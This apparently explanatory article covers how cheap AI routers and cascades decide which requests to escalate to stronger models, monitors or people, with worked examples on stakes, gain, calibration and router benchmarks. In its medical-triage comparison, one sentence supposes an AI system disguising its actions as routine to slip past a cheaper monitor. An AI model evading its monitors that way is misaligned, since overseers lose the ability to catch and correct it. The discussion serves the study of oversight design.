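# Can a cheaper AI model recognise which tasks are too hard or too high-stakes for it?

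## How a cheap model sorts work for a stronger one

A small language model answers quickly, costs little to run and gets most everyday requests right. A large one can cost many times as much and does better on some of the rest. Many companies therefore put a cheap *triager* in front of the expensive model. A triager is whatever sees every case first and decides which ones get more capable or more costly attention. To *escalate* a case is to pass it up to a stronger model, a costlier monitor or a person. A triager can err by *under-escalation*, which gives a case less capable attention than it needed, or by *over-escalation*, which gives a case more costly attention than it needed.

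Safety work relies on the same arrangement. No company can afford to have people or its best model read every conversation, so a cheap classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) screens everything, and a more expensive monitor or a person reviews only what it flags. In both uses, if the cheap model fails to flag a case it should have, the stronger model or person never sees that case and can't correct the mistake.

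The arrangement became fashionable in 2026 because of cost. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, can work for hours and spend thousands of dollars without a developer watching, as Goldman reported in *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026). In a survey that Goldman cites, 62% of organisations said an unexpected AI expense had materially altered a business decision in the past year. Companies say sorting requests saves up to 30% of the cost of running models. Most firms still send everything to the most powerful model, according to the head of Not Diamond, though that company sells a way to sort requests.

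### Routers and cascades

A *router* chooses a model based on the request, before any model has answered it. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys dozens of ways to do this, from fixed rules about length and rare words to classifiers trained on records of which models answered which past questions correctly.

Suppose someone types "Who is Buzz Aldrin?" into a chat service. The router turns the text into a list of numbers that summarises its wording and subject. From those numbers, a trained classifier estimates the chance that the small model will get the question wrong, say 8%. That is below the operator's threshold of, say, 30%, so the router sends the request to the small model, and the user reads its answer. The large model never runs. Nothing checks the answer, so the router couldn't detect the error if the small model described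 the wrong astronaut.

In a *cascade*, the system decides after the cheap model has acted, and calls a more expensive model only if a rule requires it. *Speculative cascades* (Narasimhan and Menon, 2025) illustrates this with a question about Buzz Aldrin. The small model answers in one sentence that gives Aldrin's career and mentions that he was the second man on the Moon. Because the model's confidence is high, the system returns that answer. If its confidence had been low, the large model would have started from scratch, and the user would have waited for both models.

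Some systems calculate the confidence figure from the probabilities that the small model gave to its own words, some ask the model how sure it is, and some have another small model grade the answer. FrugalGPT, a cascade that Moslem and Kelleher describe, uses a grading model. It tries models in a fixed order, and after each attempt a small scoring model reads the question and answer and produces a reliability score. The user gets the first answer to clear its threshold.

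A cascade has more information than a router because it can use the small model's answer, which often reveals problems that the question did not. However, it must run the small model on every task and a second model on each task it escalates. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) adds that a router can choose from a broad pool of models but cannot revise its choice, while a conventional cascade can reconsider an answer but cannot freely choose the next model. Many working systems combine the two.

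The best-known router is probably the one OpenAI added to ChatGPT in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It based this choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit cues such as "think hard about this". OpenAI later removed the router for users on the free and $5 plans, who then got the fast model by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

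### Difficulty, gain and stakes

The score in the Aldrin example was the chance that the small model would fail. This is one of three quantities that matter in triage, and people often confuse them.

*Difficulty* is how likely models are to fail a task. The *gain from escalation* is the stronger model's chance of success minus the cheaper model's. If the cheaper model succeeds on 60% of one type of request and the stronger model on 90%, the gain is 30 percentage points. *Stakes* are how much harm a wrong answer or a missed case would do.

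In this hypothetical example, a hospital has a small and a large translation model and can afford to send only one of three texts to the large one. The success rates are invented.

| Text to translate | Small model right | Large model right | Gain | If the translation is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take one tablet twice a day" | 98% | 98% | 0 points | A patient takes the wrong dose |
| A rhyming pun from the staff newsletter | 10% | 10% | 0 points | A joke falls flat |
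| A long, winding notice about parking permits | 55% | 90% | 35 points | Someone gets a parking ticket |

A triager that selects tasks by difficulty escalates the pun, which wastes the call because the large model does no better on it. If it selects by how much the large model would improve the result, it escalates the parking notice. Selecting by stakes escalates the dosage line, but the large model is no more likely than the small one to get that right, so it is more useful to send the line to a human translator.

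In real systems, the tasks a cheap model does worst are not always the ones a stronger model improves most. *RouteLMT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a small and a large translation model, with a budget that let 30% of sentences go to the large one. It considered an ideal router that knew exactly how well the small model had done on each sentence and sent the worst 30% to the large model. Only about three quarters of those sentences were among the 30% that the large model improved most. The rest of the budget went to sentences that would have gained less, and no better estimate of the small model's quality could have fixed that. On some sentences, the large model's translation was markedly worse than the small model's.

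Using a stronger model also brings no gain on the easiest tasks. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, told Goldman that many tasks are already "intelligence-saturated", meaning a newer, smarter model does no better because an older one can already do the job. The Aldrin question is an example. Narasimhan and Menon also print the large model's answer, which gives much the same facts as the small model's in a more formal style.

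High-stakes conversations don't always benefit from a stronger model, as changes to ChatGPT's routing show. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, likened this to the existing routing of conversations that need extra thinking, in a statement that Willison, a software developer, reposted. The trigger was different, though, because a message from someone in despair can be short and plain. OpenAI then updated its fast model and reported that, by its own measurement, the model now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did. ChatGPT began sending them to the fast model instead, according to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*.

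Companies tend to describe their commercial routers as sorting requests by complexity. Cursor, a coding tool, has a router that classifies each request by task type and complexity. Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, released a router in 2026 that scores stakes separately from complexity, ambiguity and dependence on context, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). Cloudflare's stated aim is still to balance expected quality against cost, according to its *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026). InfoQ adds that practitioners have asked how reliable a stakes score remains over a long agent session.

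LiteLLM's *Auto router context and benchmarks*, the documentation for another routing product, gives an example in which a user asks for a plan to redesign a component and then writes "Yes, go ahead". A classifier that reads only the latest message may rate it as simple, though it authorises a large piece of work. LiteLLM addresses this by also showing the classifier the earlier messages, which makes classification slightly more expensive.

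### Counting catches, misses and false alarms

Measuring a triager's performance requires a standard for which cases need escalation. These could be the cases the small model would fail, the cases the large model would improve, or the cases where a mistake would be dangerous. A triager can do well by one standard and badly by another. Under a given standard, two rates describe its performance. *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of cases needing escalation that the triager escalates. The *false-positive rate* is the share of cases not needing escalation that it escalates.

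If 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, a triager with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% catches 90 of the dangerous requests and misses 10. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless requests, which is 495. The stronger model or the human reviewer therefore receives 585 flagged requests, of which 90, or about 15%, are dangerous.

If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were dangerous, the same triager would catch 9 and miss 1. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the 9,990 harmless requests, or about 500. The reviewer would have almost as many requests to check as before, and fewer than 2 in 100 flags would be right.

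| Dangerous requests in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 4.5 on average | 0.5 on average | about 500 | 0.9% |

The bottom row matches a real figure. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 5 in 10,000, contain explicit indicators of suicidal intent and 0.01% contain signs of psychosis or mania, as The Star reported in *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* calls conversations that raise such safety concerns "extremely rare". For events this rare, the reviewer's workload depends mostly on the false-positive rate. With 10 dangerous requests in 10,000, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, a tenth of the original,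 to bring the share of correct flags back to 15%.

Rarity also makes accuracy, the share of all cases that a triager sorts correctly, nearly worthless as a measure. The triager in the first version of the example sorts 9,495 of 10,000 requests correctly, or about 95%, while one that never flags anything scores 99%.

Most triagers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a case goes to the stronger model. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases but raises more false alarms, so one triager has many possible combinations of sensitivity and false-positive rate. Researchers often summarise these in one number, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against false-positive rate as the threshold moves). The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen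 harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For example, if two dangerous requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a dangerous request with a harmless one. The dangerous request scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The AUROC does not depend on how rare the dangerous cases are, so it is useful for comparing triagers across datasets. But an operator most needs to know what share of dangerous requests a triager catches at a given false-positive rate, and this can differ widely between triagers with the same AUROC. For example, suppose one triager scores 90% of dangerous requests above every harmless one and the other 10% below every harmless one. A second scores a tenth of the harmless requests above every dangerous one and the rest below. Both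 have an AUROC of 0.90. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the first catches 90% of the dangerous requests and the second catches none. At 10%, the second catches all of them, while the first still catches 90% and cannot catch the rest without flagging every harmless request.

### The comparison with medicine

Hospitals and ambulance services sorted cases this way long before AI companies did. A triage nurse or paramedic, who has less specialised training than a trauma surgeon, sees patients first and decides who gets the scarce specialists. Clinicians call the two errors *undertriage* and *overtriage*. The comparison is useful because hospitals record what happens to patients afterwards. If a patient with internal bleeding is sent to the waiting room, the records will often include a later emergency operation or death, so researchers can count the misses. But when a router gives a question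 to the small model, usually nobody runs the large model on the same question to see whether it would have done better.

The comparison with hospital triage is weakest when someone wants the triager to fail. Patients seldom try to look well, so hospital error rates come mostly from people who wanted the nurse to find out what was wrong with them. But a person who wants help with a crime has a reason to disguise the request as homework, and an AI system that is hiding something from its monitor would have a similar reason to make its actions look routine. The cheap model may also be easier to fool than the stronger one. OpenAI reports that its reasoning models, which are slower and more expensive, are more resistant to adversarial prompts (inputs written to trick a model).

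## When theory says a case should be escalated

### Chow's rule and the option to decline

The theory starts with a simpler problem than triage, in which a program either answers a case or declines it, and declining carries a fixed penalty. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the best rule for this problem. The program should decline a case when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the penalty for a wrong answer, is more than the penalty for declining.

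Suppose a machine reads handwritten postcodes. A misdirected letter costs the post office $1, and a clerk can read the postcode for 20 cents. The machine should pass a letter to the clerk whenever its chance of misreading the postcode is above 20%.

Researchers now use the term *selective prediction* for letting a model decline cases on which it is likely to be wrong. They describe such a model by its *coverage*, which is the share of cases it answers, and its *selective risk*, which is the average loss on those cases. The *risk-coverage curve* plots one against the other. Here is the curve for five letters that the machine has a 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60% chance of misreading, if it always declines the riskiest letters first:

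| Letters answered | Coverage | Expected error rate on those letters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 21.4% |
| 4 | 80% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 60% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.0% |

Chow's rule, with its 20% threshold, picks the row with three letters. An operator who can't say how bad declining is compared with making an error could instead fix the error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases to answer and minimise errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three problems can be solved by ranking the cases by expected loss and cutting the list at a threshold.

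Ranking only requires the machine's scores to be in the right order. Chow's threshold also requires *calibration*, which means that the machine's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so "80% sure" means right 80% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. Setting a separate threshold for each class of image did better.

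### Stakes times gain

Chow's calculation leaves out the clerk's mistakes. A strong language model does make mistakes, and this changes the rule. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) worked out the best policy for a cascade of two fallible models, which is to escalate when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of the call. Chow's rule is the special case in which the second model is always right.

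Their formula treats all errors as equally bad, but stakes are easy to add. Let *w* be the weak model's chance of success on a case and *s* the strong model's. Let *H* be the stakes and *c* the extra cost of escalating. If the weak model keeps the case, the expected loss is *H*(1 − *w*). If it escalates, the expected loss is *H*(1 − *s*) + *c*. Escalation has the lower loss when

*H* × (*s* − *w*) > *c*,

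that is, when the stakes times the gain from escalation exceed the extra cost.

Suppose a shop has two tasks. Task A is to caption a blurry product photo, and a wrong caption costs $1. Task B is to check the bank details on an invoice, and a mistake costs $100.

| Task | Weak model right | Strong model right | Stakes | Value of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: caption a photo | 0.50 | 0.60 | $1 | $0.10 |
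| B: check an invoice | 0.95 | 0.99 | $100 | $4.00 |

If a call to the strong model costs 50 cents, the shop should escalate the invoice and leave the photo to the weak model. A triager that escalates whenever the weak model is less than 80% sure would do the opposite. So a model that is 95% sure of its answer may still be right to escalate.

The weak model's confidence limits how much escalation can help. If the weak model is right 95% of the time, even a perfect strong model would improve accuracy by only 5 percentage points, so escalating can be worthwhile only if the stakes are more than 20 times the cost of the call. To decide whether it is worthwhile, the triager also needs to estimate the stakes and the strong model's chance of success. Experiments are needed to show whether cheap models can judge stakes at all.

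Even people find it hard to put a dollar value on stakes. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) estimated the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis. They assumed that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, that one in 100,000 leads to a malpractice suit, and that two thirds of suits follow a genuine error. That makes one suit for every 1,500 errors. With an average payout of about $500,000, the average error costs the doctor or the insurer about $333. A patient with a missed cancer would put the figure much higher, and the rule would then escalate far more cases.

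Zellinger and Thomson also tested when a cascade is worth having, using hard competition mathematics problems. They compared each of three cascades with sending every problem straight to that cascade's large model. If delay cost nothing, the large model alone was generally better once a mistake cost more than 10 cents. This fits the rule, because when every case has the same high stakes, almost any gain from escalating justifies calling the large model. Putting a cheap model in front then mostly adds chances to accept a wrong answer. Triage is most useful when the stakes or the gains from escalating differ a lot between cases.

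One of their cascades was an exception and beat the large model even when a mistake cost $10,000. Its first model, Llama 3.1 405B, was weaker at mathematics than another first model they tried, but much better at judging whether its own answers were right. The same Llama model also graded the answers, which may have biased the results in its favour, though the authors expect this effect to be small.

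### Why the hardest tasks gain little

Sending the hardest tasks to the best model often gains little. The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for analysing test scores, shows why. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty *d*, and puts the chance of a right answer at σ(θ − *d*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). This function rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance.

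Let θ1 be the strong model's ability and θ2 the weak model's. The gain from escalation is then

σ(θ1 − *d*) − σ(θ2 − *d*).

The gain is largest where its derivative with respect to *d* is zero, which requires the S-curve to be equally steep at θ1 − *d* and θ2 − *d*. The curve is steepest at zero and flattens symmetrically on both sides, so the two points must be equally far from zero in opposite directions. This happens at *d* = (θ1 + θ2)/2, halfway between the two abilities. Both chances approach 0 as *d* becomes very large and 1 as it becomes very small, so the gain vanishes in either case.

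With abilities of 2 and 0, the numbers look like this:

| Difficulty *d* | Weak model right | Strong model right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| −1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 3 | 5% | 27% | 22 points |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5% | 4 points |

The top row has the same success rates as the invoice task. A triager that ranked tasks by gain alone would put the top row level with the hardest row and far below the middle one, although escalating a top-row task with $100 at stake is worth more than escalating a middle-row task with $1 at stake.

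In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), Wang, White and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They ranked 800 benchmark questions by how many of 26 models failed them, then escalated one fifth of the questions at a time from a cheap model to an expensive one. Escalating the second-hardest fifth raised overall accuracy by 6.3 percentage points more than escalating the hardest fifth.

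Routers are usually tuned for accuracy per dollar, which makes this worse. Such a router picks the model with the highest predicted accuracy minus a penalty for predicted cost. Hard questions tend to need long answers, and companies charge by length. Suppose escalating a question costs 5 cents in the middle row and 20 cents in the bottom row. A dollar then pays to escalate 20 middle-row questions, which yields about 9 extra right answers, or 5 bottom-row questions, which yields 0.2. A well-tuned router will therefore leave the bottom row with the cheap model. In the benchmark, escalating the fifth of questions with the shortest answers came within 1.6 points of escalating the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price.

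The router works well if only average accuracy matters. It becomes a problem if the hardest tasks also have the highest stakes, because an error about a drug interaction and an error on a quiz question lower the average equally. Wang, White and colleagues propose judging routers partly by how often they escalate questions that at least half of models fail. They argue that users would want the better model to attempt a question even if no model can solve it, but say that readers may reject this judgement. It conflicts with the stakes-times-gain rule when success is all or nothing, because escalating a question no model can solve gains nothing, however high the stakes. But a strong model's failed attempt could still be less harmful than a weak one's, and a pass-or-fail benchmark would not measure that difference.

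The difficulty at which escalation helps most also depends on who receives the case. If the strong model's ability in the table rose from 2 to 6, that difficulty would rise from 1 to 3, and the gain in the bottom row would go from almost zero to large. So it may be well worth sending a case to a human specialist even when it isn't worth sending to a slightly better model.

### When confidence alone is enough

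Most cascades use only the weak model's confidence to decide which cases to escalate. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that this loses nothing if the gain from escalating a case always rises as the weak model's chance of being right falls. The simplest example is when the second model is equally likely to be right on every case.

In the Rasch model, the weak model's confidence falls as tasks get harder. The gain from escalating rises until a task's difficulty is halfway between the two models' abilities, then falls. Ranking tasks by low confidence therefore matches ranking them by gain only up to that point. Beyond it, a rule based on confidence first escalates the tasks that the strong model is also likely to fail.

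Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated three other ways for confidence to fail, using small image-recognition networks:

- The second model may be a specialist. They paired a general network with one trained mainly on dogs. The confidence rule sent the dog specialist any photo that the general network found difficult, including photos of other things that the specialist was worse at.
- Some cases may be unpredictable. When the researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 classes, both networks could only guess on those classes. The confidence rule wasted calls on them.
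- The cases in use may differ from those in training, which is called *distribution shift*. Here the networks had seen ten times as many training images of common classes as of rare ones, and then faced a test in which all classes were equally frequent. The larger network did better on the rare classes, and a rule that used only the smaller network's confidence made poor use of that.

In all three settings, a small extra network gave a better rule for when to escalate. It was trained on past cases to predict when the second model would be right and the first wrong. It needed only the first model's output, so the second model did not have to run before the decision was made. In ordinary settings, where the second model was better on all kinds of cases, the network improved results little or not at all. It could also overfit, doing well on its training cases and badly on new ones.

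Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for how much a confidence score is worth in a cascade. It compares escalating the lowest-scoring cases with escalating the same number at random, averaged over all escalation rates. For a two-model cascade, the average advantage in accuracy is

*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − *a*₂(1 − *a*₂)(AUROC₂ − ½).

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the accuracies of the weak and strong models. AUROC₁ measures how well the weak model's score separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, and AUROC₂ measures how well the same score separates the strong model's right answers from its wrong ones.

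Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one 80%, and the score has an AUROC of 0.8 for the weak model's answers. If the score doesn't predict whether the strong model is right, its AUROC for the strong model's answers, AUROC₂, is 0.5, and the advantage is 0.24 × 0.3, or 7.2 percentage points. If the score mostly reflects difficulty that both models share, AUROC₂ might also be 0.8. The advantage then drops by 0.16 × 0.3, or 4.8 points, to 2.4. The score predicts the weak model's errors equally well in both cases, but in the second, many of the escalated questions are ones the strong model also gets wrong.

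Bouchard tested this with simulated scores that all had an AUROC of 0.9. When the scores reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model to a cascade improved accuracy on four of five benchmarks. When they also reflected difficulty shared across models, the improvement disappeared. With real scores, using more than two models did not help in 118 of 135 comparisons.

### When the larger model spoils a right answer

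The Rasch model assumes that a stronger model is at least as likely as a weaker one to succeed on every task. In practice, a large model sometimes replaces a small model's right answer with a wrong one. *Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a triager that accounts for this. The paper defines a *rescue* as a case where the small model is wrong and the large one is right, and a *harm* as the reverse. The system trains one small predictor for rescues and another for harms, and escalates the cases where the predicted chance of a rescue most exceeds that of a harm.

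The cascade's expected accuracy is the small model's expected accuracy plus the sum of these differences over the escalated cases, divided by the total number of cases. If every call costs the same, replacing an escalated case with one that has a larger difference raises expected accuracy without raising the cost. The best policy therefore escalates cases from the largest difference down until the budget runs out. The difference is the gain from escalation, so this is the earlier rule with equal stakes.

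The test used multiple-choice questions, a small Qwen3 model that scored 61.8% on them, and a larger one that scored 68.9%. Escalation would have corrected a wrong answer on 12.4% of the questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 5.3%. With half the questions escalated, the system scored 69.4%, slightly better than the large model alone. A router that had the same inputs but predicted only the small model's errors scored 68.1%.

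These results deserve little weight. The half-point lead over the large model amounts to about 13 questions, and the paper's breakdown can't be right. It reports that 69% of the calls were rescues when a quarter of questions were escalated. That is 17% of all questions, but only 12.4% could be rescued. The argument for counting harms doesn't depend on the experiment, though, because whenever harms exist, escalating more cases can lower accuracy as well as raise cost.

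### What conformal guarantees cover

All these rules need probabilities that nobody knows exactly. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that sets a threshold from past cases and still guarantees a limit on the average loss. An operator collects cases with known answers and adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. The operator then picks the least cautious threshold that keeps the average loss across all these cases within the limit. With 999 past cases and a limit of 2% errors, the threshold may produce at most 19 errors on the past cases, because (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) is 2%.

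Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, extended this to a chain of three models. Each model either accepts its own answer or passes the question on. The method limits the chance that a random question gets a wrong answer that one of the models accepted. It works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a total error budget and divides it among the stages. Only one stage can accept any given question, so the stages' errors add up to the total. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets 2 wrong, it uses 2 percentage points of the budget, although 20% of its accepted answers are wrong.
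2. On one set of past questions, the method searches for confidence thresholds that keep each stage within its share. It uses a second set to choose among the candidates by cost and accuracy, and then freezes the choice.
3. On fresh questions, it counts the wrong answers that each stage accepts and adds the imaginary worst case.
4. If every stage is within its share, the cascade goes into use. Otherwise the operator uses a fallback chosen in advance.

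With a total budget of 45% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the cascade passed:

| Stage | Share of the budget | Wrong answers accepted | Rate with the imaginary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 26.3% | 81 of 318 | 25.7% |
| GLM-4, 9B | 13.2% | 40 of 318 | 12.9% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 5.5% | 7 of 384 | 2.1% |

A 45% budget is very loose because it would allow wrong answers to nearly half of all questions, though the cascade got about 17% wrong on the final test. The cascade failed certification at a budget of 30%. The middle model on its own was cheaper and more accurate than the certified cascade on all three benchmarks, so certification did not make the cascade a good system. The guarantee also does not cover errors in fallback answers, so a cascade that always fell back would have a certified risk of zero, however bad its answers were.

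The guarantee assumes that future cases are *exchangeable* with past ones, which roughly means that if they were shuffled together, no one could tell which came later. A new group of users can break this assumption, and so can people who learn which wordings get past the triager. Sun and colleagues leave such shifts to future work. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) offers an extension that handles some of them.

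The original method also needs a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without this condition the method can fail by any amount. A cascade's final error rate can violate the condition, because the large model may get some escalated cases wrong that the small model had right. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing their thresholds before certification. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) has since provided guarantees for losses that can rise.

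Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases. If 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, a cascade could mishandle all 10 and still stay well within an error limit of 1%.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *CHOIR*, found a milder version of this in records of 4.04 million Texas road crashes. They used conformal methods to produce a range of injury levels for each driver that should include the recorded level 90% of the time. With one threshold for everyone, all seven models reached 90% overall, but each fell to 86.8% or lower for motorcyclists or for drivers without seat belts. One model's ranges included the recorded level for only 37.4% of unbelted drivers.

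Setting a separate threshold for each group brought every group to about 90%. But for the high-risk groups, the ranges spanned 3.6 to 4.6 of the five possible injury levels, which is too wide to be of much use to an analyst. The equivalent for a triager would be to escalate nearly everything in the group. The groups also have to be chosen in advance, because mathematicians have proved that no method can give an exact guarantee for every individual case without making the ranges uselessly wide.

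An operator could do the same for dangerous requests by calibrating on them alone. But to certify that a triager misses at most 1% of them, the operator needs at least 99 known examples, and the triager must catch every one. If it misses one, the operator needs 199. OpenAI estimates that 5 in 10,000 messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, finding 99 would mean labelling about 200,000 randomly chosen messages. Having testers write dangerous requests would be much cheaper, but the guarantee would then apply to requests that testers write, not those that real users send.

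## Benchmark tests of routers that see only the request

A router has to estimate each model's chance of success before any model has answered. To test how well it does this, researchers run every model on the same few thousand questions and record in a table which answers are right. The router learns from the results on some of the questions and then picks a model for each of the others. Researchers look up in the table whether the chosen model answered correctly.

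### How routers learn from past requests

The simplest method is *nearest neighbours*, or kNN. Suppose someone asks for 40 miles in kilometres. An encoder, a small language model, turns the request into a list of numbers. The router then finds, say, the 50 past questions with the most similar numbers. If the small model got 47 right and the large model 48, the router picks the small one.

A *learned correctness predictor*, like the classifier in the Aldrin example, replaces the lookup with a formula fitted to past questions. If each model has its own predictor, the router can pick the model with the highest estimated chance of success after subtracting any penalty for cost.

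Other routers learn from human preferences. People see two models' answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer, and the router learns to predict how often they would choose the strong model's answer. This works for requests that have no answer key, such as drafting a condolence letter. But people may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, and the router would learn that preference.

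Three influential early systems were designed to save money by using cheap models where possible. FrugalGPT (2023), the cascade with a grading model described earlier, uses answers as well as requests. Hybrid LLM (2024) chooses between a small and a large model by predicting how difficult the request is. RouteLLM (2024) makes the same kind of choice using human preferences.

They did poorly in later tests. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that FrugalGPT and Hybrid LLM struggled to cut costs without falling below the accuracy of the best single model. In *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), RouteLLM came ninth of 12 on a score that combines accuracy and cost. Hybrid LLM had the lowest average accuracy of the 20 methods with complete results in *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its score was identical with all six encoders, which suggests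 that its choices hardly depended on the request. However, Hybrid LLM was built to choose between two models, and that test used pools of nine or more.

### The routing plateau

Researchers who propose a new routing method usually claim that it beats the old ones, but they tend to test it on their own choice of models and questions. Lu and colleagues ran the same tests on 21 methods, using five benchmarks. Eighteen came from papers published between 2023 and 2026, and three were simple baselines such as kNN. The team tried up to 15 designs of each method with each encoder and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions.

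They compared the results with an *oracle router*, an imaginary router that knows in advance which models will answer correctly, so it fails only when every model fails.

| Benchmark | Models in the pool | Best method's accuracy | Points below the oracle | Hard questions | Share of the gap from hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.4% | 11.3 | 13% | 64% |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.4% | 14.3 | 14% | 65% |
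| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.5% | 30.5 | 43% | 81% |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.1% | 12.7 | 16% | 68% |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.9% | 11.1 | 9% | 53% |

The accuracies in the table are averages over encoders. Even with the best combination of method and encoder on each benchmark, the gap to the oracle was 10.6 to 29.4 points. The top five methods were only 0.22 points apart on average, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference among those they could compare. Plain kNN was in the top three on every benchmark.

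Two good routers could pick different models on up to 70% of questions and still score within about half a point of each other. Each succeeded on some questions that the other missed, and these differences roughly cancelled out.

Most of the gap came from hard questions, defined as those that at most three models could answer, or at most 30% of the pool if that is more. Routers chose a wrong model 5 to 12 times as often on these as on the rest. On Nine-by-30k, kNN succeeded on 34% of hard questions. Picking a model at random would have succeeded up to a third of the time, because at most three of the nine models could answer each one.

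Lu and colleagues think the routers mostly learn which models are strong overall. The routers picked the strongest models about as often on hard questions as on all questions, although the right answers to hard questions came from models across the pool. If one model is right on 80% of past questions and another on 70%, choosing the first is a sensible default, but those averages don't identify the questions where the second would be the better choice.

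More training data, a larger encoder and fine-tuning improved the routers only a little. The researchers built a larger version of Nine-by-30k, with 302,371 training questions instead of 23,027, and tested eight methods on it. The extra data alone raised average accuracy by 0.47 points, and a larger encoder alone raised it by 0.13. Fine-tuning (training the encoder along with the router) added 0.42. All three together added 1.24 points, which still left the routers 13.3 points below the oracle. kNN cannot use fine-tuning, but with the extra data and the larger encoder it matched the average of the eight other methods.

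However, the oracle overstates what a router could achieve, because it benefits from luck. If 112 models guessed independently at a four-option question, at least one would almost certainly be right, and the oracle would pick that one. Lu and colleagues checked for this on Nine-by-30k by asking each model every question ten times and taking the majority answer. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so random flukes explain little of the gap there. The check would not catch a model that gives the same lucky answer every time, and they did not repeat it on EmbedLLM, which has the largest pool of models and the largest gap.

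The plateau also reflects a slightly different task from triage. Finding the one model in nine that can supply an obscure fact is harder than deciding whether a request needs the strong model or the cheap one, so a router that is bad at finding that model could still be decent at triage.

### Six commercial routers against a coin toss

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers on the 800 questions they had ranked by how many of 26 models failed each one. The questions came from 17 benchmarks and covered coding, mathematics, office work, trivia and other subjects. The routers came from OpenRouter, Microsoft Azure, Not Diamond, vLLM, Nadir and Orca, and had 14 settings in total. The researchers noted which model each router picked, ran that model themselves and graded the answer.

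For comparison, the researchers used a router that ignores the question and picks at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheap model, and Claude Opus 5, an expensive one. They set the probability of picking each model so that the average cost matched that of the router under test.

None of the 14 settings beat the coin, and 13 did significantly worse. The other was vLLM's router, which the researchers had fitted to their own training questions. The table shows one setting from each developer.

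| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Compared with the coin | Correlation between difficulty and model ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, auto-beta (medium) | $9.54 | 73.5% | −7.7 points | 0.00 |
| Not Diamond (cost) | $22.91 | 72.5% | −8.8 points | +0.07 |
| Orca (adaptive) | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 points | +0.05 |
| Azure (quality) | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 points | +0.18 |
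| vLLM | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 point (within the margin of error) | +0.15 |
| Nadir (two models) | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 points | +0.12 |

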